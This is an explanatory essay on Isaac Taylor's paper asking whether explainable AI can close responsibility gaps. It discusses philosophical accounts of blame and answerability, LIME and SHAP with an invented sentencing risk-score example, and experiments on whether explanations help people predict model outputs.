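# Isaac Taylor's "Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?" and whether explanations can close the responsibility gap

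## Responsibility gaps and explainable AI

*Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?* (2024) is a philosophy paper by Isaac Taylor about moral responsibility for decisions that people make with the help of artificial intelligence. Taylor asks whether explainable AI (XAI), a family of techniques meant to give people some understanding of how an AI system works or why it gave an output, can ensure that someone is responsible for the outcomes of those decisions. He finds that existing techniques have significant limits, and concludes that different circumstances may need different techniques, some of which nobody has developed yet.

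The journal *AI & Society* published the paper online in April 2024 and in print in 2025 (volume 40, issue 3, pages 1695–1704). Taylor, Reader in practical philosophy at Stockholm University and a former research fellow in defence and security at the Alan Turing Institute in London, is writing a book on the same problem.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when nobody is morally responsible for an outcome that an AI system helped to bring about. Matthias (2004) introduced the idea to the debate in *The responsibility gap*, an article about machines that learn.

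According to Matthias, a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts. Philosophers usually treat these as two separate requirements. The epistemic condition requires that she know, or be able to know, enough about what she is doing, and the control condition requires that she have enough control over the outcome. Matthias instead treats knowledge as part of what it takes to be in control.

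A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* helps to separate the control that blame requires from the knowledge it requires. John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Even if John acted freely and had all the control that blame requires, it still seems to matter what he knew about the button. If he had every reason to think it was a light switch, blame looks misplaced. How much knowledge the epistemic condition demands is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists candidates ranging from awareness that the act is wrong, all things considered, to a mere capacity to notice what makes it wrong. A user who could have found out how an AI system works but never bothered to would meet the weaker requirement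 but not the stronger one.

With ordinary machines, the conditions usually settle who is responsible. An operating manual describes what a device will do in normal use, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Matthias gives the example of a candle. An owner who burns down his house while using it properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Sometimes no one is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, society accepts the loss and does not blame the technician.

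Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself and learns as it drives, storing images of the terrain with estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle took that route because of data it gathered after landing. A similar problem arises with an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Such machines learn by trial and error, so they will make some errors even if a mathematician can prove that their average performance will eventually be excellent.

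Matthias also does not think that statistics help. Knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular elevator will not make an error. This standard is demanding, since we blame a drunk driver even though he does not know whom he will hit. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without a proper warning, and some philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist build on ideas like these.

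*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* later condenses the argument into two premises. The first is that humans find it very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control and predict systems that learn in real time. The second is that a human can be morally responsible for an AI's actions if and only if humans can sufficiently control and predict it. It follows that no human is responsible where control or prediction falls short. This conclusion needs only the "only if" part of the second premise. The "if" part is tempting for anyone who hopes for a technical remedy, because it would mean that restoring prediction and control was enough to restore responsibility.

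Sparrow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most people who have considered whether machines can be moral agents have concluded that they cannot, which leaves only humans to hold responsible.

Responsibility gaps arise from opacity as well as from learning during use. Early expert systems stored knowledge in explicit rules that a programmer could read and correct. In a neural network, knowledge is spread across a large table of numerical weights, and people have to infer it by feeding in test cases and observing the outputs. The network is opaque even if its weights never change after training. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* notes that some authors now trace responsibility gaps to opacity or complexity, whether or not the system goes on learning. XAI is a response to opacity, so this is the version of the worry it has the best chance of answering.

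### Blame, liability and the duty to answer

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, pull the senses of the word apart, and place his worry under culpability: blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. Next to it they put moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, and public accountability, the same duty as it falls on public officials. (Their fourth gap concerns people who design or use AI without enough awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or enough motivation to act on it.)

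A doctor who cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis, because an opaque system supplied it, has a problem of accountability even if the diagnosis is right and there is nothing to blame anyone for. Someone may also owe an answer to many people. For an aircraft's autopilot, *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* lists the passengers first, then their families and friends, the other staff on board and the airline's managers.

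Legal liability can also exist without blame. A hospital might pay compensation for a machine's wrong diagnosis under a no-fault scheme even though nobody did anything blameworthy. The law would then treat the hospital as if it were responsible, but the review article *Responsibility Gaps* points out that this may leave the gap in genuine responsibility unchanged. The review also accepts that a requirement for explainable AI could improve public accountability and still leave a gap in culpability.

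The terms are easy to confuse because papers use them differently. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use "accountability gap" to mean that there is nobody it would be fitting to resent or blame, which is largely what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mean by a gap in culpability.

Taylor describes a responsibility gap in which nobody is morally responsible for the actions and outcomes that result from using AI in high-stakes decisions. A compensation fund would not close this gap. An explanation might, but only by affecting what a person knew, or could have known, when she acted. An explanation given a year later may fulfill a duty to answer for the action without changing what she knew at the time.

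Blame matters for practical reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if designers and users can regularly excuse themselves, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People also lose a legitimate target for their resentment and may look for a scapegoat.

### Kinds of explanation

The people who build a neural network know how each of its units computes and how training adjusted the weights, but they often cannot say what a given unit contributes to telling a cat from a dog, or why the network as a whole is reliable. XAI offers two broad ways to address this.

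The first is to replace the opaque system with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a handful of terms. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for many uses such models are about as accurate as neural networks. Many developers think they would be much less accurate for tasks such as recognising images or translating text.

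The alternative is post hoc explanation, which keeps the opaque system and explains it after training, often by approximating it with a simpler model. Some writers use "XAI" only for post hoc methods.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a system behaves in general. For instance, one might train a decision tree to reproduce a network's outputs across the full range of inputs, then read the tree. A local explanation concerns a single output. For a loan application, it may rank the features by their influence or name a change that would have reversed the result, such as a smaller debt. For a photograph, it may shade the parts that mattered most to the label. A small interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, provides both kinds of explanation, since a reader can trace one case down a branch or take in the whole tree.

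LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is among the best-known local methods. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs no access to the inside of the system, only the ability to put in inputs and collect outputs. Take a bank whose opaque system has turned down a loan application. LIME then goes roughly as follows:

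1. Start from the application as it stands.
2. Generate many altered copies of it, with a different salary here, a different credit score or total debt there.
3. Run every copy through the opaque system and record the result.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original, so that near neighbours count for most.
5. Fit a simple linear model to these weighted results.
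6. Read off the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, write *f* for the opaque system, *g* for the simple model, *z* for an altered copy and π(*z*) for its weight. The fifth step looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over all the copies and measures how badly the simple model approximates the opaque one near the original application. The last term, Ω(*g*), penalizes complexity, which keeps the features few enough for a person to read.

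A complicated curve often looks nearly straight from close up, and the method relies on this. If the coefficient for debt were −0.03 per thousand euros, an extra thousand euros of debt would lower the estimated chance of approval by about three percentage points for applications much like this one. For a very different applicant, the slope might be steeper or have the opposite sign. Because *g* only approximates *f*, their outputs can differ even for nearby cases.

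### A risk score with an explanation

The following case is invented. A court uses an opaque tool that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk that a defendant will offend again. For one young man it returns 0.72. An attribution method, meaning a local method that divides an output among the features of the input, splits the score like this:

0.40 (baseline) + 0.25 (prior convictions) + 0.12 (age) − 0.05 (employment) = 0.72

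The baseline is the tool's average score over a reference group, here past defendants in the same court. The other figures show how far each fact about this defendant moved his score from that average. SHAP, a widely used method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, guarantees that the baseline and these figures add up exactly to his score; LIME does not. SHAP adds the features one at a time and measures how much the expected score changes at each step. The change can depend on the order. Prior convictions might add 0.20 if they come first but 0.30 if they come straight after age, because a criminal record raises the tool's score more for young defendants. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order. Three features have six possible orders, and the average for prior convictions is 0.25.

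The judge learns that the defendant scored 0.32 above the average and that his record accounts for most of this. If she knows that one of the listed convictions belongs to another man of the same name, she has good reason to distrust the score. She also learns that his age raised the score, which may concern her if she regards youth as a ground for leniency, and that his job lowered it slightly. This explains how the tool arrived at one number. She does not learn how the tool treats other defendants, and the 0.25 for his record does not measure how much weight a criminal record ought to carry in a sentence.

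The judge's position differs from those in Matthias's examples because she decides what to do with the score. One of his cases is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places, such as poor rural areas, where no expert is available. Suppose the judge reads the split, passes a long sentence, and the score later proves badly wrong. If she had seen only the 0.72, she might have pleaded that she could not have known. It is an open question whether she still has that excuse after seeing the four extra numbers.

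## The argument that explanations restore responsibility

On the view that Baum and colleagues defend, the judge would lose that excuse if the extra numbers amounted to the right kind of explanation. They argue from four premises:

1. Closing a responsibility gap often takes a human in the loop, a person who decides whether to act on the system's recommendation and is directly responsible for that decision.
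2. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing.
3. To be in that position, she often needs an explanation of the recommendation.
4. Reason explanations, which present the considerations counting for or against a recommendation, suit this purpose best.

They conclude that reason-giving XAI is often the most suitable way to ensure that someone is responsible, but allow that other ways may suit other situations.

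### Why a person has to decide

Baum and colleagues' running example concerns Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. In the first version, hiring is fully automated and the software ranks April last because of her race and gender, so no person has excluded her. Like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Baum and colleagues worry about lost incentives and about victims with nobody to resent. They compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for the harm to April, the two women are morally in the same position, even though many people set up and used the system that harmed April.

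April might try to hold whoever built or bought the software indirectly responsible, by tracing the bad outcome back to an earlier fault such as careless testing. Baum and colleagues think this kind of responsibility is often unavailable. So many people contribute to a complex product that it can be hard to single anyone out, which is known as the problem of many hands. The developers may also have been unable to foresee the bias. Their data often omit characteristics such as sexual orientation, which makes testing difficult, and good overall statistics can hide unfair treatment of a small group. Or there may have been no fault at all, because the software could be the least biased that anyone could build, and better overall than a human recruiter, but still go wrong in rare cases.

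A human in the loop sees each recommendation and can reject it, so she is an obvious candidate for blame. The authors make exceptions. A driverless car may have to react before anyone could take over, let alone absorb an explanation. If such cars prove much safer than human drivers, it may be right to leave the responsibility gap open. They say the same about film recommendations, where little is at stake, but not about lethal autonomous weapons.

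### Herbert's disagreement with the software

In another version of the case, the software recommends rejecting April, again because of a hidden bias, and Herbert rejects her. A trustworthy body has accredited the software, so he isn't negligent in relying on it. He is in much the same position as John, who pressed what he took to be a light switch. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He may therefore be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

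If an explanation listed April's race and gender, Herbert could see at once that following the recommendation would be discriminatory. If it instead listed her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and check how the software rated candidates with similar profiles. He may never be certain, but he can know that he may well be discriminating. Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations make the epistemic condition easier to meet. A manager who had never heard of biased software might see nothing odd in the list, and then the blame may belong to whoever failed to prepare him for the job.

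In their main case, Herbert and the software disagree. Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and places April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good reasons, though not conclusive ones. The software leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation.

Herbert cannot tell whether the software is wrong, because of a bug or a bias against women of colour, or has picked up a pattern he missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Because he cannot compare his reasons with whatever produced the ranking, any choice to keep or drop April would be arbitrary. He does not know whether following the software would wrong April or whether overruling it would harm the company. Even if he were malicious and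 wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know which choice to make. Baum and colleagues infer that he is not directly responsible for the decision.

With a reason explanation, Herbert can find out why his assessment differs from the software's. The two may rely on different facts. If the explanation lists less work experience for April than Herbert thought she had, he can check her application. Or the assessments may rely on the same facts but weigh them differently. For example, each of April's strengths might count in her favour on its own, while the combination predicts that she would leave early. Herbert can then ask how much an early departure would matter in this job. He might still overrule the software, but he would do so knowing why it reached a different result.

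Baum and colleagues answer the objection that such disagreements are rare with a dilemma. If Herbert and the software agree, or his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless. If they disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, an unexplained recommendation undermines the responsibility he was put there to bear. The first half seems overstated, since agreement from a reliable second source can justify more confidence. The second half is the important one, because it covers the cases where the software could improve on Herbert's judgement.

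Track records are a more serious difficulty. If the software has usually been right when it and Herbert disagreed, he can defer to it without choosing arbitrarily. The authors concede this, but point out that the two may have equally good records, and that it is often hard to establish whether a company hired the best applicant. They could also reply that Herbert might learn from a good record whom to trust, but not whether this recommendation rests on April's race. So a good record weakens the argument from disagreement more than the argument from hidden bias.

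People can be poor at using advice from a system that is more accurate than they are. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the output of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time and could change their answers. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9 per cent with the system's help and 55.5 per cent without it.

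### Getting reasons from a real system

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which someone acts, mistaken or not. A person who eats spinach because he wrongly believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason but no corresponding normative reason. Herbert wants to find the software's mistakes, so he needs to know its motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues attribute reasons to software in a loose sense. A piece of information is a system's reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, which does not imply that the system is aware of anything.

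An explanation of this kind has to include more than a list of influential features. Suppose that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert and the software both treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree. The software also counts the bribe against April, as a sign of bad character. Herbert, who has low morals in this version, counts it in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. He would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but not whether the bribe had cancelled a point in her favour, counted against her, or both. A split like the judge's would not separate these roles either, because it gives each feature a single number.

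Baum and colleagues see three obstacles to obtaining reason explanations. A system may have no reasoning process to report, its reasoning may be inaccessible because it is spread across a network, or its reasoning may be too complicated for people to grasp. They suggest that developers could approximate the system, much as LIME does, by building a simpler one that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar inputs and whose workings let people attribute reasons to it. LIME's own output could be a starting point. If it highlights the snow in a photograph labelled "wolf", a user can infer that the snow was the reason for the label and that the model has gone wrong.

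This is a proposal, and the authors acknowledge that the hiring software in the example is unrealistically simple. Real systems may depend on thousands or millions of parameters. It remains open how many reasons a user should see and which of them will be relevant to her. The authors take some comfort from the fact that people's explanations of their own actions also approximate far more complex processes but are still useful. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes this comparison, denying that human and AI decision-making are equally opaque.

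### Answering to the people affected

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, justifies explanations differently in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. He accepts that users need to know what they are doing. Aristotle noted that a person may be ignorant of the instrument he is using, and a judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the tool produced it is ignorant in this way. But Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility also involves the people affected by an action, whom he calls "responsibility patients". They may ask the person who acted why she treated them as she did, and she owes them reasons.

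On this view, people should do the explaining. A technical explanation is useful insofar as it helps the judge answer the defendant. She only has to tell him what he wants and needs to know, not everything that contributed to the score. Developers and users should ask the people affected what kinds of explanation would help them. Coeckelbergh also thinks society should consider whether to allow automation in which decisions come so fast that it is always too late to ask "Why?", as in high-frequency trading and some military uses.

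This justification could hold even if explanations did not help users foresee outcomes. If judges who read a breakdown of the risk score were no better than before at anticipating which sentences they would come to regret, that would weaken an argument that explanations matter because they improve what a judge can know when she acts. But the defendant would still have a claim to hear that his record raised his score more than anything else, and he could still reply that one of the convictions belongs to another man. The explanation would have to be accurate, or the judge would be giving him a false answer.

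Only the duty to answer for the sentence remains, without blame if the sentence proves wrong. Baum and colleagues consider whether April might need only this, from someone who can cite reasons and regret a bad decision. They reply that a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent the person responsible and call for sanctions.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, connect the user's need for reasons with her moral duty to others. They treat explanation as part of that duty, which they think is reciprocal. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits must accept that the bank's employee could demand the same if they changed places. A machine cannot change places with anyone, so the duty stays with the employee. If the employee approves the system's recommendation only because the system produced it, she is acting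 as its instrument, and her decision is arbitrary. That conclusion seems hasty where she has good evidence that the system is reliable, because its reliability is then a reason of her own, though perhaps a thin one to offer a rejected applicant. Brand and Nannini accept that their case depends on explanations that truthfully represent how a system reached its output, and that researchers still dispute whether post hoc methods provide them.

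Baker and Xiang (2023) make a much broader claim in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*. They survey the technical literature and conclude that XAI is the foundation of fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. But they define accountability mainly as a model's ability to justify its decisions, which leaves open whether any person is responsible for them.

### Where the argument is most exposed

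The epistemic condition is the least controversial of the four premises. The call for a human in the loop is less secure, because it assumes that the human will really decide. Buijsman cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates using an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time and clicked less. A recruiter who stops assessing candidates carefully may well be blameworthy for carelessness, but establishing that doesn't require an explanation of the system's output.

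The link between explanation and knowledge is more open to objection. Herbert might learn about a bias from an audit of how the software treats different groups, without any explanation, though Baum and colleagues would answer that such statistics can miss it. He might also have an explanation and learn little from it. According to Buijsman, studies that gave people feature-importance scores or counterfactuals found little or no improvement in how well they relied on the system or in their overall performance. Because the participants were also no better at predicting the system's outputs, Buijsman concludes that current methods fail to make systems understandable, not that understanding is useless. In a few studies he cites, explanations designed to make the output easier to check did reduce over-reliance.

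An explanation also helps only a reader who knows what to look for. Robbins argues that explanations are useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for a decision, and that if we know this, we can use ordinary automation instead of contemporary AI. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reject the second claim. A law school might know that only college grades and test scores should count and still need a system to work out how to weigh them. The first claim is harder to reject, and it applies to Herbert, because seeing a postcode on the list doesn't help him unless he knows why a postcode might matter.

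A more basic difficulty with preferring reason explanations is that existing techniques may not be able to supply them. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP do not provide the motivating reasons they are supposed to. They regard LIME's explanations as rationalisations of the output because its coefficients change from one applicant to the next. If they are right, Herbert would be weighing his reasons against those of a simpler substitute system, and he could settle that disagreement without learning why the original software rejected April. Baum and colleagues require the simpler system to be "sufficiently faithful" to the original's behaviour. But two systems can reach the same recommendations for similar applicants in different ways, so matching behaviour may not be enough for Herbert to know whether he is discriminating.

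## Taylor's argument about the limits of existing techniques

Baum and colleagues ask what Herbert needs to know about the recommendation in front of him. Taylor examines an argument about knowledge of the future, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The responsibility gap results from people not knowing how an AI system will behave.
2. XAI techniques give people certain forms of understanding of the system.
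3. This understanding supplies the missing knowledge.
4. So XAI techniques can close the gap.

Taylor accepts the second step. Of the first, he writes only that the gap "might be thought to result" from this lack of knowledge. The third step usually goes unstated, but the argument fails without it because there are different kinds of understanding. A mechanic can understand how a gearbox works without being able to predict when it will break, and a commuter can predict when the bus will come without understanding how the company plans its routes.

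Taylor's abstract does not list the limits he finds in existing techniques, so the objections discussed below are not necessarily his.

Taylor's conclusion is fairly narrow, since it concerns only whether existing techniques can ensure that someone is responsible for the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. He allows that different circumstances may call for different techniques, so an existing one could still work in some settings. Someone who accepts his conclusion can also think that a defendant has a right to reasons, or that engineers should use LIME to find bugs.

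### The next defendant's score

Taylor wrote about sentencing in an earlier article, *Justice by Algorithm* (2023), but the judge in the following test is invented. She saw a risk score of 0.72 for one defendant, which was a baseline of 0.40, plus 0.25 for prior convictions and 0.12 for age, minus 0.05 for employment. The next defendant has the same record and also has a job, but he is fifty. The test is whether she can predict his score.

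She might keep the figures for the record and the job and leave out the one for age, which gives 0.60. Or she might assume that being older lowers the score by as much as being young raised it, which gives 0.48. Suppose, however, that the tool only distinguishes younger from older defendants, that half of the court's past defendants were young, and that age, record and employment are unrelated to one another. His score is then much lower:

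0.40 (baseline) + 0.15 (prior convictions) − 0.12 (age) − 0.05 (employment) = 0.38

For an older defendant, the same record adds 0.15 instead of 0.25. In the young man's case, prior convictions added 0.20 if they came first and 0.30 if they came straight after age. The 0.20 is an average over both age groups, so for older defendants, prior convictions must add 0.10 if they come straight after age. SHAP averages 0.20 and 0.10 to get 0.15.

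The young man's split was accurate, but the judge mistook a fact about his score for a rule about the tool. A global explanation would have helped her more. Three yes-or-no features have only eight combinations, so she could look up the score in a table with eight rows. But with twenty features the table would have more than a million rows, and she would need a simpler summary, which might be wrong about this defendant. Even the short table would go out of date if the vendor retrained the tool every month.

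The judge may not need to predict the score, because she sees it before she passes sentence and has to decide only whether to trust it. Prediction matters more to people who commit themselves to a system's outputs in advance, such as a court administrator who makes the score binding or a manufacturer that sells a driverless car. So the objection that local explanations are little help in predicting future outputs is strongest where no human reviews each output.

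Taylor's argument still has some force in the judge's case. If she cannot say how the score would change for an older man, she does not know how the tool uses age, and she may struggle to tell whether it has used age sensibly in the case before her.

### Experiments on predicting a model

"Simulatability" is the extent to which explanations let someone predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. The judge's task resembles counterfactual simulation, since she has to infer one defendant's score from another's.

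Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested forward simulation with 200 people, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants predicted whether an AI would put each of a series of jagged curves in class A or class B. Curves in class A contained an added peak and those in class B an added valley, but random ups and downs of similar size made these hard to spot. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the class but did not show which class it was, so participants had to work out that they should check whether the curve rose or dipped there. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the right answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

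The experiment used a rule the researchers had written instead of a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be and could make it less correct by sliding the heatmap sideways. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality.

| Overlap between heatmap and deciding stretch | Mean accuracy | Average correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 13.8 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
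| 70% | 54.4% | 10.9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 10.5 |

Someone who guessed would get about 10 right. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70 per cent. Reducing the overlap further made no meaningful difference.

With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others did little better than chance, and Baer and colleagues could not explain why. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 out of 20 right. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood them, correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. If the same is true of judges, a judge with a slightly wrong explanation could not rely on her feeling that she understood it.

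The typical participant spent about 12 minutes on the whole study, so a judge who used the same tool for years might learn much more. She also already knows what a conviction is, whereas the curves meant nothing to participants. But participants saw the heatmap for each new curve before they made their prediction, while the judge receives the split for the next defendant only when she receives his score.

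In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used counterfactual simulation with GPT-4, which is now an old model. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the related one whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

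Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, though they acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects reliably. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it is worrying for anyone who hopes to meet the epistemic condition through explanations, because a user could feel that she knows what the system will do when she knows barely more than before.

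The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and badly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned or when they relied on a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One person noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would classify police work as dangerous. The judge faces the same difficulty with the older defendant, because the split for the young man contains no criterion for how age and record combine.

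Language models that replaced the volunteers benefited far more. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. But the language model that Hong and Roth compared with the volunteers matched their predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. Researchers increasingly use models instead of people for such tests because human studies are hard to scale up. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states in its subtitle that these simulators "can bypass explanations". Better predictions by a machine are therefore weak evidence that a judge would understand anything better.

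The type of explanation also matters. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, later comparisons by Hong and Roth found that a model's written step-by-step reasoning was a much better guide to its answers than feature attributions put into words. But Hong and Roth caution that a model's explanation of its own answers can help people predict them without faithfully describing how the model reached them. The finding therefore may not justify replacing SHAP-style splits with written reasoning, even for systems that produce text.

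### When an explanation misdescribes the system

Baer and colleagues could measure how correct their heatmaps were because they had written the rule themselves. A judge using a real opaque tool has no known rule to check the split against.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think the problem is the idea of explaining an opaque model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, they argue, the original would not be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. So the simpler model is either unfaithful or faithful to an unknown degree. They exempt interpretable models, which provide their own explanations.

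This dilemma seems too simple. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and developers can test for it, for instance by hiding the features that an explanation highlights and seeing whether the output changes. An explanation also doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to be useful. Physics students use a frictionless model to learn why a ball rolls down a slope, although every real slope has some friction.

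The inaccuracy matters for responsibility only if it affects the decision. If the simpler model is off by 0.01, that makes no difference to the judge. But if the explanation attributes to the defendant's record an effect that came from his neighbourhood, she might pass a longer sentence on grounds she would have rejected had she known about them. The figures could still add up to 0.72, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

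Graff raises a more basic objection in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, arguing that XAI does not give a system's reasons at all. He names Baum and colleagues among those who think it does. This seriously challenges their proposal, which depends on Herbert comparing his reasons with the software's. It matters less for the argument Taylor examines, because one can know how a system will behave without attributing reasons to it, just as one can predict the tides.

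*When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion than Taylor does. It accepts that explanations have some epistemic value where people can check a system's output independently, but argues that the explanations XAI offers are never the ethically useful ones. The judge who finds another man's conviction in the file looks like a counterexample, since the split shows her that convictions accounted for most of the rise in the score. A defender of the stronger view could rightly reply that she would have found the error by reading the file, but without the split she might not have known that it mattered to the score.

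### Who gets the explanation, and when

An accurate explanation may reach someone who is not making the decision. Suppose only the vendor's data scientist sees how the tool works. She knows that it counts a criminal record more heavily against young defendants, but she never hears about this defendant. The judge knows that one of the convictions on the defendant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, but not how much the score depends on it. Together they have the relevant knowledge, but neither can see that the score is wrong.

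Whether the judge then has an excuse depends on how much the epistemic condition requires. If she could have obtained the split by asking, she may be responsible on the view that being able to know is enough. If the vendor treats it as a trade secret, she could not have known on any view, though someone may be to blame for buying a tool on those terms.

Timing also matters, because a late explanation can prevent further gaps but leaves the original one open. Suppose the defendant appeals, and six months after the sentence an expert produces an explanation showing that the tool counts unpaid parking fines as convictions. This comes too late to make the judge responsible for the original mistake, but it removes her excuse for the next case.

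Even an accurate and timely explanation may not be enough. If the law required the judge to follow the score, she could understand why it was wrong and still have no power to depart from it. XAI addresses the epistemic condition, but restoring her control would require changing the rule.

Explanations may also change whom people blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that they can make a system seem so capable that people hold it responsible, which may obscure the responsibility of the humans behind it. This worry is about perception, since the judge is still responsible for the sentence even if the defendant blames the software and never asks her to answer for it.

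Different problems call for different remedies, as Taylor's conclusion suggests. Before making a score binding, a court administrator needs to know how the tool treats defendants in general, so an interpretable model, if accurate enough, would serve her better than any number of local explanations. For a judge who reviews each case, a split may be enough to expose a mistake in the file. To find out how the tool uses age, she would do better with software that let her change the defendant's age to fifty and see what happened to the score.

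Few XAI systems seem to offer users much of this back-and-forth. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman that sorted the explanations from 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021 into seven categories. Explanations that adapted through interaction with the user contributed most to people's understanding but were the least common.

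## Rival views and the paper's reception

### Whether there is a gap to close

Taylor's question presupposes that using AI can leave nobody responsible for a bad outcome. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that it usually leaves many people responsible. He is concerned with answerability, the kind of responsibility that makes it reasonable to ask someone to justify what she did. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

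1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires fault or foresight, so Kiener calls this "strict" moral answerability. His main example is Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, but he caused it, and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. The child's parents may therefore ask him to answer for it. He might only need to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but he may not act as if it had nothing to do with him.

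Kiener supports this with an idea from the philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver cannot undo the child's death, but he has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case, not as a proof. A sceptic could say that the driver owes the parents an answer out of decency, much as a bystander ought to tell them what he saw. Kiener would reply that the driver has to account for his own conduct, whereas a bystander only has to report what happened.

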